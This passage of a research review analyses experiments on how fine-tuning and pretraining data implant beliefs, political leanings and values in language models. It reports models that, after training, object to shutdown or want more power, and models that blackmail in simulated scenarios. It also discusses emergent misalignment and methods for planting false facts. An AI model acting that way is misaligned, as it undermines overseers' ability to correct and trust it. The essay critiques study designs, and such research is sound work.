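The first two controls show that fine-tuning doesn't always reduce the gap. But the mathematics problems reduced it by 0.13, more than the false baking advice did. The study suggests that the change of subject may be responsible, but concludes that false facts specifically make truth harder to separate from falsehood. Its controls don't fully support this conclusion, because the synthetic documents may also have been an unusual kind of text for the model.

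The number of documents is another possible cause. In the larger model, the gap shrank further with each increase from 40,000 to 80,000 documents, but the smaller model showed no such pattern. A better control would use the same number of true documents, on the same subjects and written in the same way. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues used matched true datasets of this kind.

Sutradhar and Roger found a related side effect. Models that had each been trained on documents about one false fact became worse at telling real things from invented ones, such as a mineral called orrenite. A Gramenist model that says Grameus exists might therefore say the same of any god, so the experimenter should ask about the decoy gods again after training.

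The false-facts study also shows why researchers shouldn't rely on their own judgment of what a model will find implausible. Wang and colleagues had classed the claim about the dwarf planet as egregiously false, but the probe gave it a probability of 0.85 in the larger model before fine-tuning. Training on the documents raised this by only 0.09.

### From single facts to a worldview

The false-facts study also tested whether a model that learns a new belief comes to believe related claims. It measured belief in the target claim and in 20 statements that the claim should make more likely. In the smaller model, belief in the related statements rose for all three claims, but some unrelated beliefs shifted too. In the larger model, only the claim about mathematics clearly raised belief in its related statements, by 0.16 on average. Belief in the baking advice rose by 0.38, but belief in its related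 statements hardly changed.

Models can sometimes combine information scattered across training examples. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes earlier work in which models inferred a hidden concept from examples that each only partly identified it, then used the concept in new tasks. This makes it more plausible that a model could assemble a worldview from separate answers. But the doctrines of a worldview can conflict, whereas the examples of a hidden concept all support one correct value.

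Political opinions are closer to a worldview than isolated facts are. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning* trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, and found that their answers shifted less the further a question was from the training topics. The training still affected a separate task that measured gender bias. A test limited to opinions close to the training topics would have shown little about how far the change extended.

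Experiments with single facts also don't test whether a model learns which claims take priority over others. Suppose the river religion also teaches that believers must protect human life. A model could learn both this and the doctrine about dams, and act correctly on each when it came up alone. But if a user asked for help building an emergency dam to save a village from a flood, the model would have to decide which doctrine takes priority.

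## When the ideology is real, how much of the change comes from the dataset?

Pretraining covers every major real ideology, and it also teaches a model which opinions tend to go together. For example, someone who wants lower taxes on capital is more likely than average to want longer prison sentences. If we fine-tune the model on opinions about tax and the opinions it expresses about prison change too, earlier training must have contributed something, because the dataset never mentioned prison, but it is much harder to work out how much.

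*How Susceptible are Large Language Models to Ideological Manipulation?* (2024) showed that fine-tuning on openly political answers easily shifts a model's politics. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) tested whether harmless-looking data could do the same, an effect they call ideological generalisation.

### Two hundred answers about economics

Graham and colleagues fine-tuned three copies of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to the same 200 economics questions, one copy on right-leaning answers, one on left-leaning answers and one on balanced answers. A stronger language model wrote the answers, all in dry academic prose. One question asks what determines the best tax base. The right-leaning answer argues that taxes on capital and profits do a lot of economic damage. The left-leaning answer argues that a progressive system has to tax capital income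 because so much of it goes to the richest people. The balanced answer weighs efficiency against fairness and administrative cost.

GPT-4.1 isn't a base model, so the experiment can't separate the effects of its assistant training from those of its pretraining.

An LLM judge scored the models' answers on other subjects from 0 (right) to 1 (left). For each question, the shift is

Δ = s̄(fine-tuned) − s̄(original),

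where s̄ is the average score over several answers. Breadth is the range of subjects on which the average shift differs significantly from zero. The main test covered ten subjects that the training data didn't discuss, including criminal justice, medicine and history before 1900. The right-leaning data shifted the model by −0.19 on average and the left-leaning data by +0.17. Both models shifted significantly on all ten subjects.

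The experimenters asked the models eight open questions, such as "What do you think about immigrants?", 20 times each. The judge called 28% of the right-trained model's answers extreme, including some about inherited differences between ethnic groups. It found no extreme answers from the original model or the balanced one.

The experimenters had searched and read the training data to keep it on topic, so demonstration probably doesn't explain the shifts. Derivation could account for some of them. For example, the model could have derived an objection to environmental regulation from a learned distrust of government intervention, and it moved well to the right on the environment (−0.25). But it moved furthest on criminal justice (−0.32), where distrust of government could just as well be a reason to want fewer people in prison. Its shift in cultural taste is harder still to derive from economics.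 Selection explains these results more easily, because the same people often hold all of these views in pretraining text.

Fine-tuning even changed how the models chose between physical directions. In forced choices such as which way to turn at a fork, the original model chose right 44.5% of the time, the right-trained model 49% and the left-trained model 36%. No political principle implies a preference for turning left or right, so the models seem to have connected the opinions with the words "left" and "right" that people use for them. They must have learned that connection before the fine-tuning.

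### What the controls rule out

The right-leaning and left-leaning datasets are matched controls for each other because they have the same questions and the same academic style. The models fine-tuned on them ended up about 0.36 apart on a scale from 0 to 1, so the content of the answers must have caused the difference.

Graham and colleagues also asked 46 questions about hobbies, games and practical skills, such as whether jigsaw puzzles are relaxing or tedious. Scores on these barely moved, so fine-tuning hadn't made every answer look more political to the judge. Scores on a school mathematics test stayed within one percentage point of the original model's, so general damage to the model is an unlikely explanation too.

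The judge might have political leanings of its own, so the experimenters also ran a version of the test without a judge. They wrote 159 forced-choice questions, each with a left-coded and a right-coded option, and a program recorded the letter the model chose. The left-trained model picked the left-coded option 84% of the time, the balanced model 60% and the right-trained model 23%. The published results omit the original GPT-4.1, so readers can't tell how far training moved each model.

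Another check used 1,506 survey questions from the Pew Research Center and measured how closely each model's answers matched those of Democrats and Republicans, with 1 as a perfect match. The original model was closer to Democrats by 0.047. The gap shrank to 0.008 in the right-trained model and grew to 0.072 in the left-trained one. The right-trained model's gap shrank because its match with Republicans rose from 0.662 to 0.703, while its match with Democrats barely changed (0.709 before, 0.710 after). However, the balanced model moved closer to both parties, and a model might also match both better if it spread its answers more evenly across the options. The survey is therefore good evidence that the two datasets had different effects, but weaker evidence that the right-trained model became conservative.

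The economics answers were slanted on purpose, which a company's training data might not be, so the experimenters tried more realistic datasets. Training on 62 practical questions about business and finance shifted the model by −0.14 with right-leaning answers and +0.13 with left-leaning ones. Training on 50 answers to workplace questions shifted it by +0.15, about 90% of the left-leaning economics effect. The finance result is more surprising, because the workplace answers include explicit views on pronouns and on why women leave jobs, which indicate a political outlook quite directly.

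Real training data are also more varied than 200 answers on one subject. Graham and colleagues added 200 ordinary helpful answers, on topics such as programming, to the economics data and retrained both models. The left shift shrank by about half, to +0.10, but was still significant on all ten subjects. The right shift shrank to −0.02 and was significant on only two. So the left shift doesn't depend on such narrow data, but most of the right shift might.

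It's also possible that the mixed models learned less about economics in the first place. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues, 2026) found that a trained behaviour is usually stronger outside its original topic when it is stronger within it. An economics score for the mixed models would help settle this, but the published results don't include one.

### The balanced model moved right

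The balanced answers took no side, but the model trained on them moved slightly to the right on all ten subjects. The table gives average shifts for these models and two variations. For one, the experimenters rewrote the economics answers in ChatGPT's style without changing their content. The other uses the business and finance dataset. I calculated the averages from the results for each subject, so they differ slightly from the paper's headline figures.

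| Training answers | Right-leaning | Balanced | Left-leaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economics, academic style | −0.20 | −0.05 | +0.19 |
| Economics, chatbot style | −0.13 | −0.02 | +0.16 |
| Business and finance | −0.13 | −0.01 | +0.15 |

Compared with the original model, the right-leaning and left-leaning academic answers had almost equal effects. The balanced model is a better control because it was trained on the same questions in the same way, and compared with it, the left-leaning answers had a clearly larger effect (0.25, versus 0.15 for the right-leaning answers).

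Graham and colleagues conclude that even balanced economics has right-coded implications relative to GPT-4.1's usual views. The chatbot-style version has the same content but produced a much smaller shift, which casts doubt on this conclusion. The academic style may explain the difference, because either the model or the judge associates it with a certain kind of person.

The balanced model may also have moved to the centre. On economics questions held out of training, the original model scored 0.54 and the balanced model scored 0.50, the midpoint of the scale. A model that starts slightly left of centre and learns to present both sides will appear to move right.

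Results from Gemma-3 12B, an open model from Google, are similarly ambiguous. The experimenters fine-tuned it on the same data and measured the shifts in two ways.

| Training answers | Shift, LLM judge | Shift, forced choice |
|---|---|---|
| Right-leaning | −0.039 | −0.179 |
| Balanced | −0.060 | −0.065 |
| Left-leaning | +0.087 | +0.069 |

According to the judge, training on the balanced answers moved Gemma further right than training on the right-leaning answers did. But Gemma started at 0.582, so both models were still left of the midpoint after these shifts. In the forced choices, the three models fell in the expected order, and the right-leaning data appeared to have a larger effect than the left-leaning data, whereas the judge's scores suggested the opposite. The Gemma results therefore support the claim that opposing datasets pull a model in opposite directions, but the size of each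 effect depends heavily on the test.

The judge's scores for Gemma also changed less than those for GPT-4.1. Model size could be one reason. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found consistent emergent misalignment in models above 200 billion parameters but not in those below 70 billion, though size may affect political opinions differently.

### Control questions that moved

Graham and colleagues ran a similar experiment on science and pseudoscience. They fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 answers about food safety and had the judge score answers from 0 (rigorously scientific) to 1 (credulous, in the manner of wellness culture). One dataset had plain scientific answers, another had pseudoscientific ones, and a third kept the accurate content but used the voice of a wellness magazine.

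On health questions, the wellness-voice model's score shifted by +0.49 and the pseudoscience model's by +0.88. But their scores also shifted by +0.27 and +0.59 on the negative control, 46 questions about hobbies and games that had shown almost no shift on the political scale. Scores on a negative control should stay roughly the same, so these shifts suggest that the judge was partly scoring the voice of the answers.

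Other figures suggest the same. The original model scored 0.34 on the hobby questions and 0.10 on the health questions, even though an opinion about a hobby such as jigsaw puzzles is unlikely to be pseudoscientific. When the experimenters put five wellness-voice examples in the original model's prompt, its score changed slightly more on the hobby questions than on the health questions.

Subtracting the control's shift from the health shift wouldn't solve the problem. The control, a model trained on plain scientific answers, fell by 0.27 on hobbies but by only 0.06 on health, where it had little room to fall.

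A separate test gives much better evidence of a change in behaviour. The experimenters wrote 40 prompts in which users describe delusions or dangerous plans, such as reducing their insulin, and the judge scored how firmly the model pushed back. The original model scored 0.74, the wellness-voice model 0.58 and the pseudoscience model 0.10. But the pseudoscience model's accuracy on the mathematics test also fell by 16 points, so general damage may explain some of its result.

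### Does amplification measure what fine-tuning adds?

To estimate what fine-tuning adds, Graham and colleagues compared each trained model with a few-shot baseline. They gave the original GPT-4.1 five questions and answers from the training set, described them as its own earlier answers, and told it to keep the same perspective and values on all topics. This last instruction makes the comparison more cautious, because it encourages the prompted model to generalise. They repeated the test with five different sets of examples. Amplification is the difference between the two shifts:

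amplification = Δ(fine-tuned) − Δ(few-shot) = s̄(fine-tuned) − s̄(few-shot).

The original model's score cancels out, so anything that holds back the prompted model increases the amplification.

| Test questions | Data | Fine-tuned shift | Few-shot shift | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economics | Right-leaning | −0.23 | −0.22 | −0.01 |
| Economics | Left-leaning | +0.26 | +0.22 | +0.04 |
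| Ten other subjects | Right-leaning | −0.20 | −0.01 | −0.19 |
| Ten other subjects | Left-leaning | +0.19 | +0.15 | +0.04 |

On economics, prompting did nearly as well as training. On the other subjects, prompting with the left-leaning examples produced almost four fifths of the left shift that training did. The right-leaning examples produced only about a twentieth of the right shift, and on criminal justice they moved the model left. The paper describes prompting as a preview, which takes little compute, of which way fine-tuning will push a model. That holds for the left-leaning economics data but is doubtful for the right-leaning data.

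Amplification probably doesn't measure how much the model learned. If it did, the right-leaning data would have taught the model more than four times as much as the left-leaning data, which is hard to believe when both datasets answer the same 200 questions in the same style. A more likely explanation is that GPT-4.1 already leans left, and its training as an assistant makes it less likely to express right-wing views on sensitive subjects. Five examples may not overcome that tendency, whereas fine-tuning does. If so, the model had already learned the right-wing views in pretraining, and fine-tuning mainly made it more likely to express them.

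Such a change still matters to anyone who deploys the model, but the amplification score would partly measure how strongly assistant training had suppressed those views.

In another odd case, fine-tuning a model on answers by a snobbish lover of classical music moved its views on criminal justice by only −0.04. Putting five of the same answers in a prompt moved the original model left by 0.19. The formula therefore gives an amplification of −0.23, although fine-tuning hardly changed the model's views.

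The few-shot model also sees only five answers, while the fine-tuned model trains on 200 answers four times. The answers are about 150 words each, so all 200 would fit in a single GPT-4.1 prompt. Testing prompts with 5, 20, 80 and 200 examples would show whether the few-shot shift keeps growing as examples are added.

#### Models trained to claim consciousness

Graham and colleagues tried their baseline on an experiment by Chua and others, who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on ordinary data mixed with 600 short answers in which the model claims to be conscious. The fine-tuned model then expressed related preferences, such as wanting more power or objecting to being shut down. Across 20 such preferences, it expressed them 31.5% of the time on average. The original model expressed them 27.4% of the time with ten of the training examples in its prompt, and 82.3% of the time with an instruction to pretend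 to be conscious.

The few-shot model, given ten examples, expressed the 20 views about as often overall as the fine-tuned model, but the two models' rates for individual views differed by about 14 percentage points on average. The fine-tuned model expressed a wish for more power in 51% of answers and the few-shot model in 87%. For sadness when a conversation ends, the rates were 24% and 2%.

As with Pythia's refusals, the result depends on the baseline prompt. Amplification is about +4 points against the few-shot baseline and −51 against the instruction to pretend. In the economics experiment, telling GPT-4.1 to be an economist who emphasises market efficiency shifted its economics answers by −0.35, further than fine-tuning did. The experimenters preferred the few-shot baseline because this instruction changed the model's tone more than its ideology. Their choice is reasonable, but if tone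 can change the judge's score this much, it could also have affected the fine-tuned models' scores.

Persona prompts don't always have such strong effects. Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2025), in *Probing the Subtle Ideological Manipulation of Large Language Models*, trained three smaller models to express a range of political positions and found that explicit prompts added only minor improvements.

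#### When a prompt fails

If prompting the original model reproduces a fine-tuned model's behaviour, the behaviour was available without the training. But the behaviour may have been in the original model even if the prompt fails to reproduce it, as emergent misalignment shows.

*Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes the original case, fine-tuning on insecure code. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that neither of the matched controls, secure code and insecure code presented as educational, made models broadly misaligned. These controls suggest that the apparent intent behind the insecure code led to the misalignment.

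When Graham and colleagues put examples of the insecure code in GPT-4.1's prompt, the model remained well behaved, averaging 94.2 out of 100 for alignment on eight questions. A fine-tuned model averaged 87.8, and almost two thirds of the gap came from one question, which asked the model for its wish. By the logic of amplification, fine-tuning added nearly all of the misalignment.

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a small set of directions in a model's activations before any fine-tuning on bad data. Keeping the activations free of those directions during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to the original model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned. The original model could already behave this way, so a failed few-shot prompt would have been a poor guide to what it had already learned.

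The wording of the prompt also matters. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) found that harmful examples caused broad misalignment in susceptible models when the prompt presented the examples as behaviour to continue, but much less when it presented them as evidence to consult.

Political opinions on different topics may also depend on shared neurons. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, trained left-leaning and right-leaning versions of a model on each of six topics, and looked for neurons whose activity differed between the two versions on every topic. Copying these neurons' activity from a right-leaning version into the original model made its opinions more right-leaning across topics. The rest of the network could therefore turn that activity into political opinions before any fine-tuning.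 Freezing the neurons during fine-tuning reduced the spread to other topics by only about 20%, so they can't be its only cause.

The same dataset can shift different starting models in opposite directions. In *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained different pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 on the same insecure code. Some became more misaligned and others slightly safer. It therefore makes little sense to attribute a fixed share of the change to the dataset.

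### Country music, sports teams and old bird names

A dataset can shift a model's politics without containing any political argument. Graham and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 casual answers about music. One version of the answers expressed a preference for country music and a dislike of filthy lyrics, while the other expressed a preference for pop, indie and hip-hop. The first shifted the model's views on the ten subjects by an average of −0.22, slightly more than the right-leaning economics answers did. The second shifted them by +0.15.

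The classical-music snob model had less consistent politics, moving right on personal relationships but left on the environment and non-Western politics. Graham and colleagues write in their workshop slides that they don't really know the mechanism, but that models seem to adopt specific personas instead of becoming purely right-wing. The persona selection model would predict this.

Terry (2026) tested a weaker cue in *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences*. Terry fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 99 examples that named a team from the American South as the model's favourite, and another copy on 98 that named a team from a coastal state. Each model then rated its support for nine political positions or parties on a scale from 0 to 9. Terry had registered the questions in advance and expected the Southern model to become more conservative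 and the coastal model more liberal.

Both models changed a lot, but in much the same way. Each became more supportive of gun rights and of abortion. Terry suggests that the training may have taught them to express opinions at all, since the original model usually denied having any, or may have made them less coherent. When asked to explain its rating of 1 out of 9 for gay marriage, the Southern model sometimes defended the rating, sometimes said it had meant 9, and sometimes called marriage equality a basic human right.

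If Terry had trained only the Southern model, its greater support for gun rights could have looked like proof that it had picked up Southern politics. But Terry also trained an opposing coastal model, which shifted similarly, so the region of the teams probably wasn't the cause.

The music answers may have worked better because they gave reasons and expressed attitudes, while the sports answers contained only a team's name. The regional cue may also have been muddled if the coastal list included Southern states with a coastline, such as Georgia, but the paper doesn't specify whether it did. The two experiments also used different models and tests, so they don't establish that music reveals more about politics than sport does.

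Historical periods can act as a similar cue. Terry describes work by Betley and others in which a model trained to give nineteenth-century names for birds began to act in general as though it was from the nineteenth century. A natural matched control is to train another model on the modern names of the same birds. If only the first model changes, the cause is the age of the names rather than the subject of birds. Even then, the dataset would only have pointed to the period. The model must have learned about nineteenth-century politics and machines in pretraining, because a list of bird names contains nothing about them.

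### Conversations and documents

The form of the training data may also affect how far a view spreads. *Understanding LLM generalization through fine-tuning*, which trained models on liberal and conservative conversations, also trained models on synthetic documents about factory farming, the gig economy and medical overdiagnosis. The documents changed the models' attitudes on questions directly about those subjects, but not on loosely related ones. They also had no effect on separate tasks, whereas the political conversations did. The study concludes that training on stated preferences changes a model's actions more readily than implanting beliefs as facts does.

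The conversations may also have had broader effects than the documents because of leakage. Liberals and conservatives are familiar characters from pretraining, while documents about medical overdiagnosis don't identify a character nearly as clearly. Fine-tuning on the conversations could therefore have drawn out more of what the model had already learned.

Format could also matter by itself. *From Style to Facts* trained Gemini 1.5 models on a range of datasets and found that they generalised knowledge much better from questions and answers than from articles. The comparison between conversations and documents changed the format, the subject and the kind of claim at once, so we can't tell which was responsible.

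A better test would present the same left-leaning views on economics once as conversations and once as documents, with the same number of words in each. Repeating the test with an invented creed would help separate the effect of format from that of pretraining leakage. If training on conversations still generalized further than training on documents, a political persona learned in pretraining couldn't be the whole explanation.

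## What happens when the pretraining data itself is changed?

Most of the researchers discussed so far worked with pretrained models they couldn't change, so they had to infer what those models already knew. A more direct test is to hold the fine-tuning fixed and change what came before it. Two copies of a model train on different text, both go through the same fine-tuning, and the experimenter gives both the same questions. If r(E, F) is the rate of a behaviour after earlier data E and fine-tuning data F, then

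contribution of the earlier data = r(E₁, F) − r(E₀, F).

For the river religion, one copy of the model could pretrain on a corpus that includes thousands of pages about river-worshippers, and the other on the same corpus without them. Both copies would then train on the same 5,000 answers. Because the experimenter controls which copy trains on those pages, any difference in how often the copies decline the hydroelectric brochure must come from the pages, apart from random variation between training runs. The experimenter doesn't have to find the right prompt for a base model or make an invented creed as detailed as Catholicism.

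### Why most studies change midtraining instead

Changing the pretraining data is difficult because it takes a lot of compute. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on 550 billion tokens, to remove one subject from pretraining. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, point out that every change to a corpus also requires a full round of post-training before anyone can measure its effect.

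Midtraining takes much less compute because the experimenter starts with an existing base model and adds documents. *Stress-Testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) used between one million and one billion tokens. But every copy of the model has the same original pretraining, so the experiment measures what the added documents contribute, not what the original text contributes.

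Nutter and colleagues propose a cheaper shortcut called grafting. They train the base model on the documents, record how its parameters change, and add that change to a finished chat model:

θ(grafted) = θ(chat) + Δ(documents).

Grafting reuses the existing post-training, but it can be misleading about what survives that training. Nutter and colleagues tested it on 120-billion-parameter models that another group had midtrained on documents about a constitution, a written set of values for an AI. After supervised fine-tuning, the midtrained model blackmailed in 31.5% of runs of a simulated scenario, and its control in 37%. With 400 runs each, a gap that small could be chance. After reinforcement learning, the rates were 32.5% and 45%, a clearer difference. The grafted models blackmailed in only 1.2% and 0.2% of runs. Post-training after midtraining had apparently removed much of the documents'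 effect, and the grafted models never went through that step.

### Matching the control for the amount of text

A model midtrained on documents about a creed has seen the creed, but it has also trained for longer than the original model. In a separate experiment on Qwen3-14B, Nutter and colleagues removed the difference in training length. They midtrained one copy on a mixture of ordinary web text and synthetic documents about an AI concerned about animal welfare. For the control, they replaced each synthetic document with web text of the same length in tokens. They then gave both copies the same post-training on 200,000 examples.

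An LLM judge scored how strongly the models showed the concern, from 0 to 100. The midtrained model scored 46 and the control 29, so the documents contributed about 17 points. The control also provided a baseline for measuring belief. On average, it assigned a 53% probability that the invented companies and people in the documents were real, although it had never seen those documents. The midtrained model assigned about 95%, and without the control, most of that figure might have been mistaken for learning.

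The experimenters also trained the finished control model on the animal-welfare documents, as many researchers do with synthetic documents. This version scored 66, so training on documents after post-training can exaggerate the effect the same documents would have earlier. The training also reduced accuracy on school mathematics problems from 82% to 3%.

Unrelated web text controls for the amount of training but not for the kind of text. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* compared models midtrained on documents about well-behaved AI, models midtrained on documents about badly behaved AI, and a model with no extra midtraining. In tests based on ordinary chats, both kinds of document improved alignment by similar amounts. Someone who had used only the documents about well-behaved AI could easily have attributed the improvement to their message. In tests where the models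 acted as agents, neither kind made a noticeable difference. Which kind a model had seen mattered only in tests close to the documents' own subject.

### One set of examples and three sets of documents

Baines and colleagues used both kinds of control. They invented a world in which AI clerks assign trading voyages to crews of sailors. A clerk might follow the Qalvori charter, a set of rules that don't involve price, or choose the cheapest crew. Under the charter, a crew qualifies only if it has enough skill, has done fewer than three voyages that week, and has any specialty the voyage requires. The voyage goes to the qualifying crew with the fewest voyages that year, and three more rules break ties.

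One copy of GLM-4.5-Air, a model with about 110 billion parameters, was midtrained on documents about clerks who follow the charter, another on documents about clerks who maximise profit, and a third on the same total amount of unrelated text. All three then learned the task from the same 8,192 examples, in which the correct crew under the charter was always also the cheapest. The examples therefore taught the models how to answer without showing which rule determined the answers.

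The test used new cases in which the two rules disagreed. The first row of the table gives the share of cases in which each model chose the charter's crew. For the other rows, the experimenters repeated the fine-tuning with some or all of the examples changed to favour one rule.

| Fine-tuning examples | Charter documents | Unrelated text | Profit documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All fit both rules | 90% | 37% | 5% |
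| 2% favour profit | 13% | 5% | 0% |
| 2% favour the charter | 92% | 77% | 38% |
| All favour the charter | 98% | 98% | 92% |

The first row clearly shows earlier data determining what a model learns from later data. The fine-tuning examples were identical, but the documents raised the result from 5% to 90%. Someone who tested only the charter model without knowing about its midtraining might have concluded that the examples had taught it to respect the charter.

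The other rows show that small changes to the fine-tuning data can alter this result. Compared with unrelated text, the charter documents contributed 53 points when every example fitted both rules, but only 8 points when 164 of the 8,192 examples favoured profit, and nothing when every example favoured the charter. The contribution of earlier data therefore depends on how much the fine-tuning data leave undecided, so a researcher can't measure it once and subtract it from later results.

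The 2% reversed the charter model's preference but only weakened the profit model's, though by a great deal, since that model still chose the cheapest crew somewhat more often than the charter's crew (46% against 38%). Baines and colleagues therefore overstate the result when they write that the 2% was enough to reverse the models' preference in either direction. Most of these figures come from a single training run, and midtraining had no effect at any dose on the smallest model they tried, which had 4 billion parameters.

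The type of fine-tuning matters too. Baines and colleagues trained a different model with reinforcement learning, instead of supervised examples, on the same kind of ambiguous case. When the model answered without reasoning first, the charter documents raised its rate of charter choices by only about 8 points over the control.

### Replacing worked examples with descriptions

The charter experiment also tested whether a model can act on a rule that its fine-tuning never demonstrated. Seven clauses of the charter can decide which crew gets a voyage, and five of them decided cases in the fine-tuning examples. The other two, the weekly limit and a tie-break in favour of crews with more deferrals that quarter, appeared in the midtraining documents but never decided a fine-tuning case.

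This time all the fine-tuning examples favoured the charter. Models with and without charter midtraining learned the five demonstrated clauses almost perfectly, so the midtraining documents added nothing on those clauses. On the two held-out clauses, the documents raised the rate of correct choices from 19% to 53% in GLM and from 26% to 37% in Gemma 3 27B.

Those gains could still come from imitation. About half of the documents contained worked examples, such as a memo that compares four crews and awards the voyage to the one with the most deferrals, and a model trained on many such memos could follow the pattern in a similar case. Baines and colleagues therefore replaced the documents containing worked examples of the two held-out clauses with the same number of tokens of documents that only described the clauses. Without demonstrations to imitate, a model that still applied the clauses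 would have had to derive a decision from a statement of the rule, much as the Gramenist model had to derive a refusal from a doctrine about monoculture.

The models did worse. Baines and colleagues report that the uplift from midtraining was "reduced by a factor of 0.73" for GLM and 0.35 for Gemma. The uplift is the gain over the control on the two held-out clauses, 34 points for GLM and 11 for Gemma. The wording doesn't settle whether the factor is the share that was lost or the share that remained, and the difference is large:

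| Model | Control | With worked examples | Descriptions only, if the factor is the share left | Descriptions only, if it is the share lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5-Air | 19% | 53% | about 44% | about 28% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 26% | 37% | about 30% | about 33% |

On the first reading, GLM kept most of its gain from descriptions alone, which would be fairly good evidence of inference, but on the second it lost most of that gain. Gemma's gain is 4 to 7 points on either reading, which could just be variation between training runs.

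A related experiment on Gemma 3 12B is easier to interpret. The experimenters removed worked examples of all seven clauses and fine-tuned on the ambiguous cases. The control chose the charter's crew 22% of the time, compared with 37% for the model given only descriptions and 65% for the model given the usual documents. Descriptions alone produced 15 of the 43 points of increase, or about a third of the effect. Some of the behaviour seems to come from inference, but worked examples account for more of it.

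Two details of the design complicate the comparison. The sample description that Baines and colleagues print includes a short illustration in which two named crews are tied and the crew with three deferrals goes ahead of the crew with one. This is close to a worked example, so the descriptions may have allowed some imitation. Conversely, a model trained on descriptions may have learned the rule less well, as the Gramenist model did with single-grain bread. The experimenters wrote a quiz on the clauses that could check this, but they used it on two of their other models.

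#### Fine-tuning on half of the rules

Baines and colleagues got a stranger result when they midtrained models on documents about "Python 4", an invented version of the programming language, and then fine-tuned them on solutions that used four of its rules. Four other rules appeared only in the documents. In tests written to require one of those four, GLM used the right rule 75% of the time before this fine-tuning and 50% after 1,024 examples. Gemma 4 12B fell from 48% to 9%. Control models that had never seen the documents almost never used these rules, so the knowledge came from midtraining and the fine-tuning suppressed it.

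One possible reason is that the solutions were correct Python 4 programs that used none of the other four rules, and the models learned to write programs like that. If the same happens with creeds, fine-tuning a model on half of a creed's doctrines could make it less likely to act on the other half, and it would look as though it had never known those doctrines.

The models also solved more of the problems whose reference solutions used the held-out rules, but mostly without using those rules. For example, they multiplied matrices with nested lists instead of Python 4's own operator. The improvement is therefore little evidence that they had adopted the rules.

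### Documents that give different reasons for one preference

In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues midtrained models on documents about a model specification, which sets out how a model should behave and why. They reported that models fine-tuned on the same data generalised differently depending on which documents they had seen. Baines and colleagues tried to reproduce this with six models. One set of documents linked a liking for cream cheese to affordability, and another linked it to America. They tested whether, after fine-tuning on data that expressed this liking, a model would favour cheap things in general or American things in general, depending on its documents.

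Documents about America might make a model more favourable to America by themselves, whatever the fine-tuning contains. Baines and colleagues therefore calculated the interaction between documents (D) and fine-tuning (F) for a trait T:

T(D and F) − T(F only) − T(D only) + T(neither).

Suppose a model's score for favouring America is 0.2 when it is trained on neither the documents nor the cheese data, 0.2 with the cheese data only, 0.5 with the documents only and 0.7 with both. The interaction is 0.7 − 0.2 − 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.2. The documents added 0.3 on their own and another 0.2 by changing what the model learned from the cheese data. This has the same form as the two-by-two comparison of real and invented creeds, but here the experimenters control both factors, so the interaction can be interpreted causally.

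Six of the twelve interactions were clearly positive, one was marginal and five could have been zero. The largest were +0.199 for affordability in Mistral-Nemo and +0.160 for America in Llama, but neither model showed a clear effect for the other trait. In OLMo, Qwen and Mistral-Nemo, the documents about America produced stronger support for America without the cheese data than with it.

The second part of the reproduction supported Li and colleagues' findings more than the first. It tested their published models on simulated tasks in which a model working as an agent can behave harmfully. After the same fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-32B had a misalignment score of 0.03 if it had first trained on the specification documents and 0.48 if it hadn't. When Baines and colleagues trained their own versions, they got 0.06 and 0.44. For Qwen3-32B, however, the published models scored 0.11 and 0.14. These results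 support the central claim that identical fine-tuning data can generalise very differently after different documents, but the size of the effect varies too much between models to predict.

### Changing the data from the first token

Midtraining studies don't show whether earlier exposure would matter more. Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, tested this by altering the corpus throughout pretraining. They wrote a constitution for an AI assistant and had a language model add short reflections to about 10% of the documents. Each reflection is a first-person comment on the preceding text, based on the constitution and citing its relevant articles. The reflections average 53 tokens and make up about half a percent of the training text.

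The models had 3 billion parameters and were pretrained on 500 billion tokens. One version had no reflections in its data, one had reflections from the start, one had the same reflections only in midtraining, and a fourth had them at both stages. Another version without reflections was filtered: it was not trained to predict harmful documents, which made up 5.5% of the tokens. Every version then went through the same fine-tuning on 300,000 conversations, with answers written in the voice of the constitution's persona.

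The two versions with reflections from the start followed the constitution best. On moral dilemmas that the training had never targeted, the version with reflections from the start chose the risky option about 18 percentage points less often than the unmodified version and about 19 points less often than the midtraining-only version. When the experimenters ranked the values behind the models' choices, truthfulness and justice came first for the versions with early reflections, while learning and creativity came first for all the others. These included the filtered version, so removing harmful text was evidently not enough to change the model's values. Midtraining worked at least as well as early exposure for resisting jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's refusals.

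The midtraining-only version had learned from the same reflections and still behaved like the unmodified model on the dilemmas. Adding documents only in midtraining takes less compute, but finding no effect there doesn't show that similar text in pretraining would have had none. Scale also matters, since with smaller models and a fifth of the data, early reflections improved on the unmodified model by only about 2 points on the dilemmas.

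Minder and colleagues also ran their own version of the held-out clause test. They removed every fine-tuning conversation that cited a particular article of the constitution, then asked questions to which that article applied. The unmodified model never cited the missing article. The model with early reflections cited it at 21% of its usual rate, averaged over five articles. These citations must have come from pretraining, although citing an article shows less than acting on it would.

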